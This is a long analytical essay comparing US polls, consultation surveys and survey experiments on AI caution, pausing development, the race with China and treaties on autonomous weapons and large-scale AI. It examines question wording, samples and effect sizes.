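Neither pollster told respondents that a careful United States would fall behind. A voter could therefore choose caution while believing that American companies would stay ahead anyway, as many people who follow AI probably did in 2025. The results show that avoiding harm sounds more urgent to most people than winning a race, but not that most people would accept losing it.

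### When caution may cost the lead

Change Research, a polling firm, surveyed 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7, 2026, and made them choose between stricter AI rules and protecting the American lead. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority chose stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. This question is more demanding than Gallup's because it proposes making rules stricter instead of keeping them in place, and the downside is a possible Chinese lead instead of a delay.

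The poll is good evidence that most voters don't treat the race with China as a decisive argument against regulation. But "a majority" could mean 51 percent or 80 percent, so the poll is little help in estimating how many people the argument persuades.

The firm had asked 2,299 registered voters a similar question in March 2025. In that survey, the possible downside of stricter rules was that American companies would become less competitive globally, and a majority again preferred the stricter rules. Most voters also supported maintaining the American lead and slowing China's AI development. Because these were majorities of the same sample, at least some people wanted to slow China and still preferred stricter rules at home to more competitive companies. Swartz concludes that voters value both goals but that most put safety first when they have to choose.

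The Politico Poll of September 2026 is less encouraging for advocates of restraint. Public First conducted it online from September 13 to 15 among 2,064 adults, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk "significant" and 26 percent called it moderate.

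These add up to 63 percent, but respondents were "split on whether it's acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind" to reduce the risk, according to a Politico summary quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). Politico added that many respondents, particularly Trump voters, also prioritized keeping a lead over other countries, including China.

Public First also asked the same people about a pause without mentioning a rival. Forty-eight percent said AI is "good enough" and companies should pause development to reduce the risks. Thirty-one percent wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. A pause therefore led by 17 points when the downside was lost benefits, but opinion was divided when it was falling behind.

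This comparison is the best evidence in these polls that people care about staying ahead of China, because the respondents, pollster and dates were the same. It isn't conclusive, since the questions differed in more than the mention of falling behind, and "split" could still mean that one side was a few points ahead. But slowing down is a milder proposal than pausing, and in 2023 it was much more popular than a legally enforced pause. If falling behind made no difference to people, slowing down should have had more support than pausing here too.

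Sixty-three percent saw at least a moderate risk, but only 48 percent wanted a pause. So at least 15 percent saw such a risk without choosing a pause, even before the possibility of falling behind came up.

Gallup's 2025 survey found that public opinion on a related subject, AI-enabled autonomous weapons, can reverse depending on what other countries do. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39 percent of adults supported developing these weapons and 48 percent were opposed. But 53 percent were in favor of the United States developing them if other countries did so first, and 32 percent were opposed.

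That question sets a stronger condition than the AI regulation polls do. Change Research and Politico described a lead that the United States might lose, while Gallup described rivals that had already acted. People may react more strongly to a rival's weapon than to a possible disadvantage, and the idea of matching an enemy's weapons is much older than AI. The 14-point rise in support is therefore a poor estimate of how many people would abandon a pause if China refused to join, but it does suggest that answers about a possible loss could understate the reaction to an actual loss.

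### Does support fall as the cost rises?

The table groups the main questions by what caution might cost. The wording is shortened.

| What caution might cost | Pollster and sample | Choice | Cautious answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Gallup, 2025, US adults | Maintain safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules | 80% | 9% |
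| Speed | Quinnipiac, September 2026, 1,202 adults | Support or oppose requiring independent safety standards even if development slows | 86% | 9% |
| Speed | Axios Harris, 2025, US public | Develop AI slowly and get it right, or develop it quickly and accept mistakes | 77% | 23% |
| Not stated, but going fast would make the US first | AI Policy Institute, June 2024, 1,040 people | A careful, controlled approach, or being the first country to get extremely powerful AI | 75% of each party | Not reported |
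| Not stated, but going fast would outpace China | AI Policy Institute, June 2024, same sample | Use the US advantage to stop any country building powerful AI, or build it as fast as possible | 50% | 23% |
| Not stated, but going fast would keep the US ahead | Fox News, December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
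| The US lead | Change Research, April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules even if China may take the lead, or protecting the lead | Majority | Minority |
| The US lead | Politico Poll, September 2026, 2,064 adults | Whether slowing down and possibly falling behind is acceptable to reduce the risk | Split | Split |

Mentioning a rival as a reason to hurry seems to make little difference to support for caution. Caution is favored by 77 to 86 percent of respondents when the only tradeoff is speed, and by 75 to 80 percent in two of the three questions where going fast would put or keep the country ahead. The exception is the question on the AI Policy Institute's proposal to stop every country from building powerful AI, which goes much further than caution.

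Support for caution seems to fall when caution might mean losing the lead to China. That makes sense if people respond more to what they could lose than to the word "China". But the terms "majority" and "split" are too vague to show how large the fall is, and the two results may be close. If 53 percent accept falling behind, one pollster could call that a majority and another a split.

The questions also ask about four different policies: keeping existing rules, requiring independent standards, making rules stricter and slowing development. Many people would support one but not another. Pollsters could probably get a decline like the one in the table by proposing increasingly strong measures, without mentioning another country.

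Undecided respondents also make these polls harder to compare. Eleven percent of Gallup's respondents were unsure, and 27 percent of the AI Policy Institute's took neither side on stopping every country, while the Fox News and Axios Harris results include almost no undecided respondents. Among people who took a side, support for caution was 90 percent in the Gallup poll, 91 percent in Quinnipiac's, 80 percent in Fox News's, 77 percent in Axios Harris's, and 68 percent in the AI Policy Institute's question about stopping every country. These figures look a little more like a steady decline, except that the Axios Harris question mentioned no rival and still found less support for caution than the Fox News question.

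The timing of the polls also matters. The AI Policy Institute asked its questions more than two years before Quinnipiac did, when AI was much less capable and fewer people used it. Public First began its interviews on September 13, 2026, the day after Dario Amodei called for a joint slowdown and the same day that Trump rejected the idea. Respondents who followed the news had just heard the president argue for staying ahead, and some of his supporters may have repeated that argument in their answers. Quinnipiac still found 86 percent support for safety standards less than two weeks later, so the news had hardly turned the public against caution in general.

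Pollsters could measure the fall in support more directly by asking the same question before and after people hear the China argument, or by running an experiment that changes only the sentence about China.

### Party differences

Democrats are usually more cautious than Republicans, but the difference is small when caution means giving up little. In Gallup's survey, 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of both Republicans and independents chose safety rules over speed. In *Trump and AI*, 80 percent of Democrats, 73 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of independents put safety ahead of innovation. In 2024, the AI Policy Institute found no difference between the parties in support for the careful approach.

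People are more divided over a pause. In the Politico Poll, 58 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters wanted one, compared with 44 percent of Trump voters. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 28 percent of Harris voters and 40 percent of Trump voters wanted companies to keep building powerful AI. Harris voters favored a pause by 30 points, while Trump voters favored it by four, a margin that could easily be chance.

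Harris and Trump voters disagree more over how to respond to AI than over how dangerous it is. Seventy percent of Harris voters and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, and the same share of each group thought it almost certain.

The possibility of losing the lead to China probably divides the parties further. In March 2025, Swartz found that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents favored stricter rules when the downside was less competitive American companies. In April 2026, when the downside was losing the lead over China, Swartz reports a clear partisan difference, although more Republicans still wanted regulation than opposed it. Republican support may have fallen from a majority to a plurality. If it did, the reference to China could be the reason, but Republicans had also spent another year hearing Trump and his allies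 argue that regulation would help China.

However, some Republican voters prioritize safety in AI while believing that Trump prioritizes innovation. *Trump and AI* found that 42 percent of Republicans thought he prioritized innovation and 28 percent thought he prioritized safety. Since 73 percent of Republicans prioritized safety themselves, at least 15 percent must have differed from what they saw as his position. Forty percent approved of his handling of AI policy and 42 percent were not sure, but 77 percent approved of his performance as president, 23 percent disapproved and virtually none were unsure. Many Republicans apparently hadn't formed a view of his AI policy yet, so their opinions could still shift considerably in either direction.

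### Working with allies

Most of these questions have respondents choose between the United States developing AI cautiously and developing it quickly. In 2025, Gallup also asked whether the United States should develop AI with other countries. Vigers and Lall report that 42 percent wanted it to work with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19 percent preferred a smaller group of its closest allies and 14 percent wanted it to work independently. About a quarter chose none of these.

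Fifty-eight percent of Democrats favored a broad coalition, compared with 30 percent of Republicans. That 28-point gap is much larger than the nine-point gap between the parties on safety rules. Still, only 19 percent of Republicans wanted the United States to work alone, and more of them preferred working with allies of some kind.

These answers are weak evidence of support for an international AI agreement. Some respondents may have wanted allies to build AI faster together, since a coalition could pool its researchers and computer chips to stay ahead of China. Others may have hoped that allies would agree on common safety rules, which a majority of likely voters supported in the AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey. Either way, China would remain outside the group, and the United States would still have to decide how much of its lead to risk.

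## Surveys that present the case against restraint and then ask for a verdict

A before-and-after question can measure how much support for caution falls when people consider that the United States might lose its lead. Polls that only describe that possibility don't show the size of the drop precisely. In the main before-and-after example, support for limiting American AI fell steeply once voters had considered China. A public consultation survey shows where people end up after hearing both sides. In the main survey of this kind, about three-quarters of adults backed a treaty banning autonomous weapons, even after reading that countries that cheated would gain an advantage.

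### The same question before and after China

The before-and-after figures come from America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024). McLaughlin & Associates, a Republican polling firm, surveyed 2,000 registered voters online from May 11 to 14, 2024, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Gingrich 360, the company of former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich, leads the project, and McLaughlin is the company's polling partner. The project offers "strategic messaging guidance" as well as opinion research, so part of its work is finding out which arguments persuade voters.

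McLaughlin first asked voters whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that "put limits on its development". Voters then read that a slowdown in American AI could put China and its Communist Party in the lead worldwide, and were asked which was the greater risk to the safety of the American people. Forty-three percent chose China becoming the leader, 36 percent chose rapid development in the United States and 22 percent didn't know. McLaughlin then asked whether the party would comply with international limits on AI, and repeated the opening question with "Now" added at the start.

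| Voters | Limits, before | Speed, before | Limits, after | Speed, after | Lead for limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 19% | 50% | 33% | 47 points, then 17 |
| Republicans | 66% | 19% | 50% | 35% | 47 points, then 15 |
| Democrats | 64% | 24% | 50% | 36% | 40 points, then 14 |
| Independents | 67% | 14% | 51% | 26% | 53 points, then 25 |
| Baby boomers and older | 73% | 14% | 52% | 30% | 59 points, then 22 |
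| Generation Z | 55% | 34% | 53% | 35% | 21 points, then 18 |

Overall, support for limits fell 16 points and support for speed rose 14, so the lead for limits shrank by 30 points. The share choosing neither rose only from 15 to 17 percent. Among voters who took a side, 78 percent preferred limits before the China questions and 60 percent did afterward.

America's New Majority Project concludes that the threat of Chinese leadership "can soften support for restrictions", but that rapid development is "still a minority position". This summary is fair, and fairly candid for a sponsor whose questions favored speed. Chinese leadership was the greater risk to 43 percent of voters, but only 33 percent wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, so at least 10 percent saw Chinese leadership as the greater risk and still didn't choose speed.

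The full report says, less precisely, that "14% of Americans changed their opinion" in favor of rapid development. Fourteen points is the net change, or the share of voters who switched to favoring rapid development minus the share who switched away from it. If 20 percent had switched to it and 6 percent had switched away, support would have risen by the same 14 points.

Based on the totals, at least 16 percent of voters must have changed their answer, because support for limits fell by 16 points. As many as 84 percent could have changed if nearly everyone had switched sides. The true figure is surely much closer to 16 percent, but McLaughlin would have to match each voter's two answers to find it.

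### How much of the shift came from China

Repeating a question can change the answers. Right after two questions about the Chinese Communist Party, some voters may have guessed what McLaughlin was testing and gone along with it. Others, having just called Chinese leadership the greater risk, may have felt that speed was now the consistent answer. Both effects would exaggerate the influence of the China argument. But voters who remembered choosing limits earlier may have chosen them again to stay consistent, which would hide some of that influence.

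The 30-point fall combines the effects of being asked twice, the warning about Chinese leadership and the question about compliance. McLaughlin could have separated the first effect from the other two by asking a random half of the voters about something other than China in between.

Between the two identical questions, the voters also heard only one side, with nothing new about the dangers of AI or the reasons for limiting it. Some people who switched to favoring speed might have switched back if supporters of limits had replied, as they could in a real campaign. The survey is better evidence of how voters react to unanswered arguments against limits than of what they would think after a debate.

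Even so, the differences between groups suggest that the warning mattered. Generation Z's answers hardly changed, and that group was the least worried about Chinese leadership: 23 percent called it the greater risk, while 53 percent chose rapid development in the United States. Among baby boomers and older voters, whose answers changed the most, the figures were 49 and 31 percent. If repeating the question had caused the shift, younger voters' answers should have changed too. However, the Generation Z figures come from at most 300 people and could easily be off by six points.

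The parties fit this pattern less neatly. Democrats were slightly more worried about rapid American development than about Chinese leadership, by 41 to 37 percent, yet their margin in favor of limits fell by 26 points. Republicans were more worried about China, by 47 to 35 percent, and their margin fell by 32 points. Support for limits ended at 50 percent in both parties. So in May 2024, even right after reading about the Chinese Communist Party, voters showed almost none of the partisan division that appeared in 2026 polls about losing the AI lead.

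McLaughlin asked about policies for Americans and did not offer voters limits that also applied to China. The warning assumed that China would continue developing AI, so the final 50 percent roughly measures support for unilateral restraint. Half of voters would accept some limits on American AI despite the risk that China would take the lead, but McLaughlin did not ask how strict those limits could be, and "limits" could mean anything from a safety test to a ban.

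### Earlier evidence from AI weapons

In August 2018, Brookings, a Washington think tank, used a similar design in an online survey of 2,000 adult internet users. It asked, "Should AI technologies be developed for warfare?" Thirty percent answered yes, 39 percent no, and 32 percent were unsure. It then asked the same people what they thought "if we know adversaries already are developing them". Forty-five percent now answered yes, 25 percent no, and 30 percent were unsure.

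Firm opinions changed the most. "Definitely yes" rose from 18 to 29 percent, and "definitely no" fell from 27 to 16 percent. "Possibly yes" rose four points and "possibly no" fell two. Among men, 51 percent supported developing the weapons once adversaries had them, compared with 39 percent of women.

Gallup found nearly the same pattern in 2025, when Vigers and Lall reported that a majority would support American autonomous weapons if other countries developed them first. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults between April 25 and May 5, and strong support rose by 13 points to 25 percent. The headline names China, but the question was about other countries in general.

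In both surveys, support for AI weapons went from nine points behind opposition to 20 or 21 points ahead. The margin also moved by about 30 points in the McLaughlin survey, but the questions were so different that the match is probably partly luck. The answers also mean slightly different things. McLaughlin repeated its question exactly, so voters who gave a different answer had either changed their minds or not had much of an opinion. Brookings and Gallup added a condition, so a person who opposes AI weapons but wants the United States to have them if its enemies do would answer no and then yes without changing their mind.

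Still, people who already assumed that rivals were building AI weapons had little reason to answer the two Brookings questions differently. Support rose 15 points when the question mentioned rivals, which suggests that many people hadn't been thinking about them before. The same could easily be true of people asked about an AI pause with no mention of rivals.

### How a public consultation survey works

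The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland's School of Public Policy tries to find out what people would recommend if they were making policy. Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call its method a "policymaking simulation". Experts on each side of the debate review the text beforehand to check that the briefing is balanced and the arguments are the best available.

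The Program for Public Consultation used this method in *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to ask about a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which can fire on a target without a human decision. It surveyed 1,202 adults from several opt-in panels between July 30 and August 7, with a margin of error of 3 points. To screen out careless or dishonest respondents, the researchers asked what people had done in the past week and included answers like winning an Olympic gold medal.

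The survey took about 20 minutes and asked about the treaty last. By then respondents had considered five proposals for regulating AI within the United States and judged 22 arguments, half for regulation and half against. They then went through these steps.

1. The briefing explained that AI already helps some weapons find and lock onto targets. It gave the military's reason for going further, which is that thousands of weapons could operate without thousands of people controlling them, and the concern that such weapons might fire on civilians.
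2. The proposal would let AI find a target but require a human to decide whether to fire. A United Nations agency would enforce the ban, with access to information about members' weapons and the right to inspect them. Members would put pressure on other countries to ban the weapons too.
3. Respondents rated one argument for the treaty, then two against it, then a reply from the supporters. They called each one very convincing, somewhat convincing, somewhat unconvincing or very unconvincing.
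4. They read the proposal again and rated how acceptable it was from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable".
5. They said whether they favored or opposed the United States working with other nations to create the treaty.

Arguments for the treaty came both first and last. This order may have raised support a little, since the reply about the dangers of untested weapons was still fresh in people's minds when they gave their verdicts. The program could have tested this by reversing the order for half of the sample.

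### The verdict on the weapons treaty

Seventy-four percent favored the treaty and 26 percent opposed it. Support was 75 percent among Republicans, 77 percent among Democrats and 63 percent among independents. According to Kull and colleagues, the program found 81 percent support in 2024 using the same arguments. The Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a set of slides from that 2024 survey, gives the ratings for each argument, though two slides have the labels "in favor" and "against" swapped.

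| Argument, shortened | Side | Convincing, 2024 | Convincing, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons that operate without human control are far too risky | For | 89% | 81% |
| AI weapons are more accurate and keep soldiers safer, and countries outside the treaty or cheating on it would gain an advantage | Against | 54% | 60% |
| Existing treaties already ban weapons that kill indiscriminately | Against | 60% | 64% |
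| Nobody will know how well these weapons work until they are used in war | For | 77% | 74% |

The argument about rivals matters most for opinion on China. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Program for Public Consultation's press release for the survey, describes it as a warning that restraint by the United States and its allies could give enemies an "upper hand". The questionnaire used milder wording, telling respondents that countries or terrorist groups that refused to sign, or signed and cheated, "will have an advantage over those who do sign and abide by it". The argument ended, "We should not tie our arm behind our back."

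The argument for AI weapons convinced 60 percent of respondents, including 65 percent of Republicans and 58 percent of Democrats. Before it mentioned rivals, it said that humans make errors in combat, that AI weapons would probably kill fewer civilians, that people would still oversee them and that fewer soldiers would die. Someone who cared only about the soldiers could call the whole argument convincing, so the 60 percent doesn't measure how many people worry about rivals.

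Respondents also saw no country named in the argument. Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* notes that more than 100 countries support a ban, while the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India, South Korea and Israel do not, but the treaty briefing did not include this. If respondents had known that Russia was likely to refuse to sign, they might have found the warning about such countries more persuasive.

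Sixty percent of respondents found the argument against the treaty that ended with rivals convincing, and 74 percent favored the treaty, so at least 34 percent must have done both. Only 22 percent found that argument very convincing, compared with 48 percent for the warning about weapons without human control. Most people seem to have accepted that the treaty had a drawback and thought it was worth having anyway.

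Support was softer than the verdict suggests. Sixty-six percent rated the treaty above 5 for acceptability, 18 percent called it just tolerable and 16 percent rated it lower. At least 8 percent must have favored a treaty they considered no better than tolerable. The verdict question also had no "not sure" option, which pushed undecided people to pick a side.

### Why support was lower in 2025

Support fell by seven points between the two surveys, more than sampling error would usually produce. The share of people who found the rival argument convincing rose by six points in 2025, but the party figures don't fit the idea that this caused the fall. Among Republicans, that share rose from 56 to 65 percent, but support for the treaty fell by only two points. Among independents, the argument became slightly less convincing, while support fell from 78 to 63 percent.

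A change in the sample probably explains much of it. The 2024 survey covered 3,610 registered voters from one company's panel, while the 2025 survey covered all adults and used other panels. People who aren't registered to vote tend to follow public affairs less closely. The share of independents who said they had heard a lot or some about recent developments in AI fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 53 percent in 2025, although AI was in the news far more by then. The independents in the later survey evidently differed from those in the earlier one, and they were also less supportive of all five domestic proposals the program had tested in 2024.

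Some of the change may also have been a real shift in opinion. Republican support for government testing of AI programs that make important decisions rose from 76 to 84 percent, so Republicans increasingly favored regulating AI at home while their support for the weapons treaty stood still or fell. But the decline did not continue, and may have reversed. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports 79 percent support for a weapons treaty among 2,509 adults in February 2026, including 81 percent of Republicans.

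### Why the two designs give such different results

Voters in the McLaughlin survey favored limits by 50 to 33 percent after considering China. Respondents in the Maryland survey favored a weapons treaty by 74 to 26 percent after considering the case against it. Leaving out the McLaughlin voters who chose neither side raises support for limits to 60 percent, which is still 14 points below support for the treaty.

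The main reason is probably that the two proposals deal with rivals differently. McLaughlin's voters had to choose how fast Americans should develop AI, and were warned that China could take the lead if they chose badly. The Maryland treaty would bind other countries and use inspectors to catch cheating, which partly addresses the concern that rivals would gain from it.

Views on autonomous weapons can depend heavily on what other countries do. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 48 percent opposed American development of these weapons (55 percent of those with an opinion), but 53 percent supported it if other countries developed them first. In another survey a few months later, 74 percent favored a treaty against them. If both surveys reflect the same public opinion, at least 27 percent of Americans favor such a treaty but would also support developing the weapons if other countries did so first.

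The Maryland respondents also heard from both sides, with a reply to every argument against the treaty. Those who were worried about rivals then read about malfunctions, hacking and civilian deaths. McLaughlin's voters read a warning but no reply to it. A public consultation survey may better reflect what opinion would be after a long national debate, while a before-and-after question may better reflect opinion in the first week of an advertising campaign.

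The Maryland program asked for a verdict only after presenting the arguments, so its surveys can't show how many people the case against the treaty dissuaded. Its 2026 questions are a rough substitute for asking beforehand. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) explains that the researchers picked policies that had won bipartisan support in earlier surveys with briefings and arguments, then asked about them in a sentence or two, with the answers "favor" and "oppose".

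The short question on a weapons treaty found 79 percent support, and the versions with arguments found 81 and 74 percent. If the case against the treaty had greatly reduced support, the short version should have scored much higher than both. The arguments for and against probably came close to canceling out, although the samples and dates differed and the short version, as quoted in the release, left out the UN inspectors.

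### From weapons to AI in general

A ban on autonomous weapons is a narrow international AI agreement. It would prohibit only one military use of AI, and its rule, that a human decides whether to fire, is easy to understand. The United States could sign it and keep training the most powerful AI systems in the world. Supporters of the ban do not have to give up economic growth, medical research or the American lead in AI, so opponents of an AI pause can consistently favor it.

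People also distinguish between studying a weapon and using it. In a February 2026 Morning Consult poll reported by ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, 21 percent of respondents supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, while 49 percent wanted to research but not deploy them. Seventy-one percent agreed that the country should develop them to understand the technology and defend against enemies, even if it chose not to deploy them. A pause on AI development would rule out this compromise because it would stop the research too.

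The weapons result shows that most Americans would accept international inspections of a sensitive technology, including their own country's, after reading that others might cheat. An agreement to limit advanced AI would need something similar. But the 74 percent figure does not measure support for such an agreement, which the Maryland program has asked about directly.

In its 2024 survey, the program proposed a treaty on "large-scale AI programs". Member countries would agree on regulations to keep these programs secure against hackers, prevent them from causing major unintended harm and ensure that humans could always shut them down. An international agency would inspect members' projects. The briefing mentioned experts who feared that AI could become uncontrollable and others who considered those fears unrealistic.

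Seventy-seven percent favored this treaty, including 71 percent of Republicans and 84 percent of Democrats. That was only four points below support for the weapons ban in the same survey. In February 2026, again without arguments, national support was still 77 percent. The questionnaire from Program for Public Consultation (2026) briefly described the US "actively working with other nations" on a treaty to regulate large-scale AI and did not mention an agency or inspections.

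The 2024 question about a large-scale AI treaty is much better evidence on AI in general than the question about the weapons ban, but it left out the argument about rivals. Respondents read one argument against the treaty, which 58 percent found convincing. The argument was that a global agency would gain sweeping power to inspect private businesses and would violate national sovereignty. It included nothing about China refusing to sign, or signing and secretly carrying on as before. The treaty also dealt with safety and security rather than the speed of development, so someone could favor it and still want American companies to stay ahead.

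The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 question on shared safety standards did include that argument and named China. Among likely voters who took a side, 68 percent supported the standards, nine points below the Maryland figure for a proposal that sounds milder. Naming China may account for some of the gap, but the question also included other objections, and respondents had no briefing beforehand.

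## Experiments that vary the arguments or what other countries do

Polls about AI and China usually differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell whether mentioning China changed the answers. A survey experiment can isolate that effect, but researchers have run few on AI. In the main one, from 2018, short articles about a US-China AI race barely changed opinion. In experiments on autonomous weapons, Americans became more willing to build them when they learned that other countries were doing so. No published experiment appears to vary whether China joins an AI agreement or complies with it, and the nearest evidence comes from climate policy.

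### What random assignment adds

In a typical experiment, each person reads one version and answers once, so repeating the question can't affect the result. Researchers assign the versions at random, so the groups should be alike even in ways nobody measured, such as how many people click through without reading.

Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, argues that the comparison between groups remains valid even if the question is slanted in some other way, because every group sees the same slant.

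An experiment is better evidence of the difference in support between groups than of the level of support in either one. If a question's wording favors restraint, support might be 75 percent in one group and 65 percent in the other, when fairer wording would have produced 60 and 50. Both levels would be too high, but the ten-point gap would still be informative. The gap could differ among other people, though. Volunteers who like technology might react less to a warning about AI than the general public would.

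### Three articles about an arms race

*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports an experiment on 2,000 adults whom YouGov surveyed between June 6 and 14, 2018. Zhang and Dafoe publicly registered their analysis plan, which makes it harder to search for a striking result afterward.

Every respondent read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. For 510 people, the text ended there. The rest read one of three continuations:

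- The nationalist article (505 people) said that some military and technology leaders wanted much more investment to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo that compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risk article (493 people) warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not control, causing accidents that involved cyber and nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk calling competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of World War Three.
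- The common-humanity article (492 people) gave the same warning but ended with Stephen Hawking, who said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, and that researchers could also create it "for the good of the world".

Respondents then rated two statements, in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should "work hard to cooperate with China" to avoid the dangers of a race, even if that meant "giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages". Its examples of cooperation were common safety standards and joint work between American and Chinese labs.

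| Article | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risk | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The remaining respondents in each group, more than a third, were neutral or didn't know.

The cooperation statement is useful apart from the experiment because it names China as a partner and includes a drawback, which pollsters rarely do. Even people who read no article agreed with it by about three to one. But the survey took place more than four years before ChatGPT was released, and common safety standards are a much smaller commitment than a pause. Someone could also agree that the United States should try to cooperate and still want it to race ahead if China refused.

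Only the war-risk article clearly changed any answers, by reducing agreement with military investment. The nationalist article, which was closest to the usual argument about China, did not increase support for investment.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the 2024 McLaughlin survey, where the lead for limits on AI shrank by 30 points after voters considered China. McLaughlin's opening question did not mention China. In the 2018 experiment, even people who read no article had just learned about the arms race, and the investment statement included a warning about falling behind. The nationalist article added arguments to a worry everyone already had in mind, so the experiment can't show what happens when a pollster brings up China for the first time.

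### What the "27%" measures

Zhang and Dafoe write that the war-risk article lowered agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The share of people who agreed fell by three points, from 49 to 46 percent, so the 27 percent is easy to misread as a 27-point drop or as about a quarter of supporters changing their minds. The three-point drop could be chance, but the six-point rise in the share who disagreed is harder to explain that way.

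The 27 percent is a fall in the average score. Zhang and Dafoe scored answers from 2 for "strongly agree" to −2 for "strongly disagree", and assigned the overall average to people who said they didn't know. Scored this way, the published answers average about 0.61 among people who read no article and 0.45 among those who read the war-risk article. The drop is about 0.17 before rounding, or 27 percent of 0.61.

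The drop is small, at 0.17 points on a scale four points wide. Expressing it as a percentage makes it look larger than it is, because the percentage depends on where zero falls on the scale. If the same answers were scored from 1 to 5, the average would fall from 3.61 to 3.45, or by about 5 percent.

There is also some reason to doubt that the effect is real. The war-risk and common-humanity articles differed only in their final quotation, yet the common-humanity article had no visible effect on support for investment. In the two groups combined, 48 percent agreed with investing more, compared with 49 percent of people who read no article. Musk's mention of World War Three may have been more alarming, Hawking's hopeful ending may have offset the warning, or the difference may have been due to chance. The experiment compared each of three articles with no article on two statements, for a total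 of six comparisons. If none of the articles had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 26 percent chance that at least one would pass the usual test of statistical significance.

### Wanting to compete and cooperate

Zhang and Dafoe also checked whether people who favored investing in military AI were less likely to favor cooperating with China. The two views were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no consistent relationship.

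The Center for the Governance of AI's *Additional data analysis results*, an appendix to the same study, reports a figure of −0.12 among people who read the war-risk article and between −0.06 and −0.01 in the other groups. The war-risk article may have made the two policies look more like alternatives, but the differences between groups are small enough to be due to chance.

About 48 percent of the whole sample agreed with investing and 49 percent with cooperating, so about 24 percent would have agreed with both if the answers were unrelated. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the relevant chapter of the study, reports that 29 percent of those who favored cooperation also favored investment. That is hard to reconcile with the near-zero correlation between the two answers, since it would make supporters of cooperation far less likely than average to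 favor investment. The figure makes more sense as 29 percent of all respondents.

So roughly a quarter of Americans, perhaps slightly more, favored both policies. Some of them may have agreed with whatever they read, which would also make the two policies appear to conflict less than they do. But a person could reasonably favor both. Governments often build up their weapons while negotiating to limit them, and someone who wants the United States to bargain from a strong position would agree with both statements.

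People were less sure that cooperation would happen. Each respondent considered three of five issues and estimated the chance that the two countries could cooperate on each. The average was highest for making AI systems safe and aligned with human values, at 48 percent, and lowest for preventing surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties, at 40 percent. The average for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons was about 43 percent, going by the published answers.

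### When other countries build autonomous weapons

Experiments on autonomous weapons come closer to varying what a rival does. Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, published one of the earliest in *Research & Politics* in 2016. Some respondents gave their opinion of the weapons without any context, while others first read about circumstances that might justify them, such as protecting American troops. Without context, 48 percent opposed the weapons, 38 percent favored them and 15 percent were unsure. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary.

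Horowitz said in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* that people's moral qualms "go away" when they hear that adversaries are already developing and deploying autonomous weapons. That overstates the effect on the public as a whole, since about a third of respondents in Gallup's 2025 survey still opposed American AI weapons even if other countries developed them first. Horowitz also used a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit), so the size of the effects he found may not apply to Americans in general.

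A 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that most respondents opposed autonomous weapons. In *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), she criticized Horowitz's experiment for testing only circumstances that made the weapons more attractive. No group read that the weapons might malfunction, turn on their operators or kill civilians indiscriminately. Carpenter preferred to ask people how they felt and let them explain why in their own words.

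Horowitz replied that her survey had already shown that the public was opposed, and that he wanted to know how firm the opposition was. Some of his respondents also read that the weapons were no more effective than others. He added that few people know much about the subject, so politicians and campaigners will supply arguments in any real debate, and a poll without them measures only an instinctive reaction.

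Both have a point. His experiment shows that some arguments can raise support, which is all he says he was testing, but it can't show where opinion would settle once people had also heard the opposing arguments. An experiment on an AI pause could have the same problem. If every version described China racing ahead and none described an American system escaping human control, the researcher would learn only how to make the pause less popular.

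A more recent experiment, *AI on the Battlefield?*, surveyed 2,500 Americans and measured support for lethal autonomous weapons separately from support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield, two attitudes that other surveys tend to combine. Americans became more supportive of the weapons when told that rivals or allies were already developing them, but competition from other countries did not change support for cooperation.

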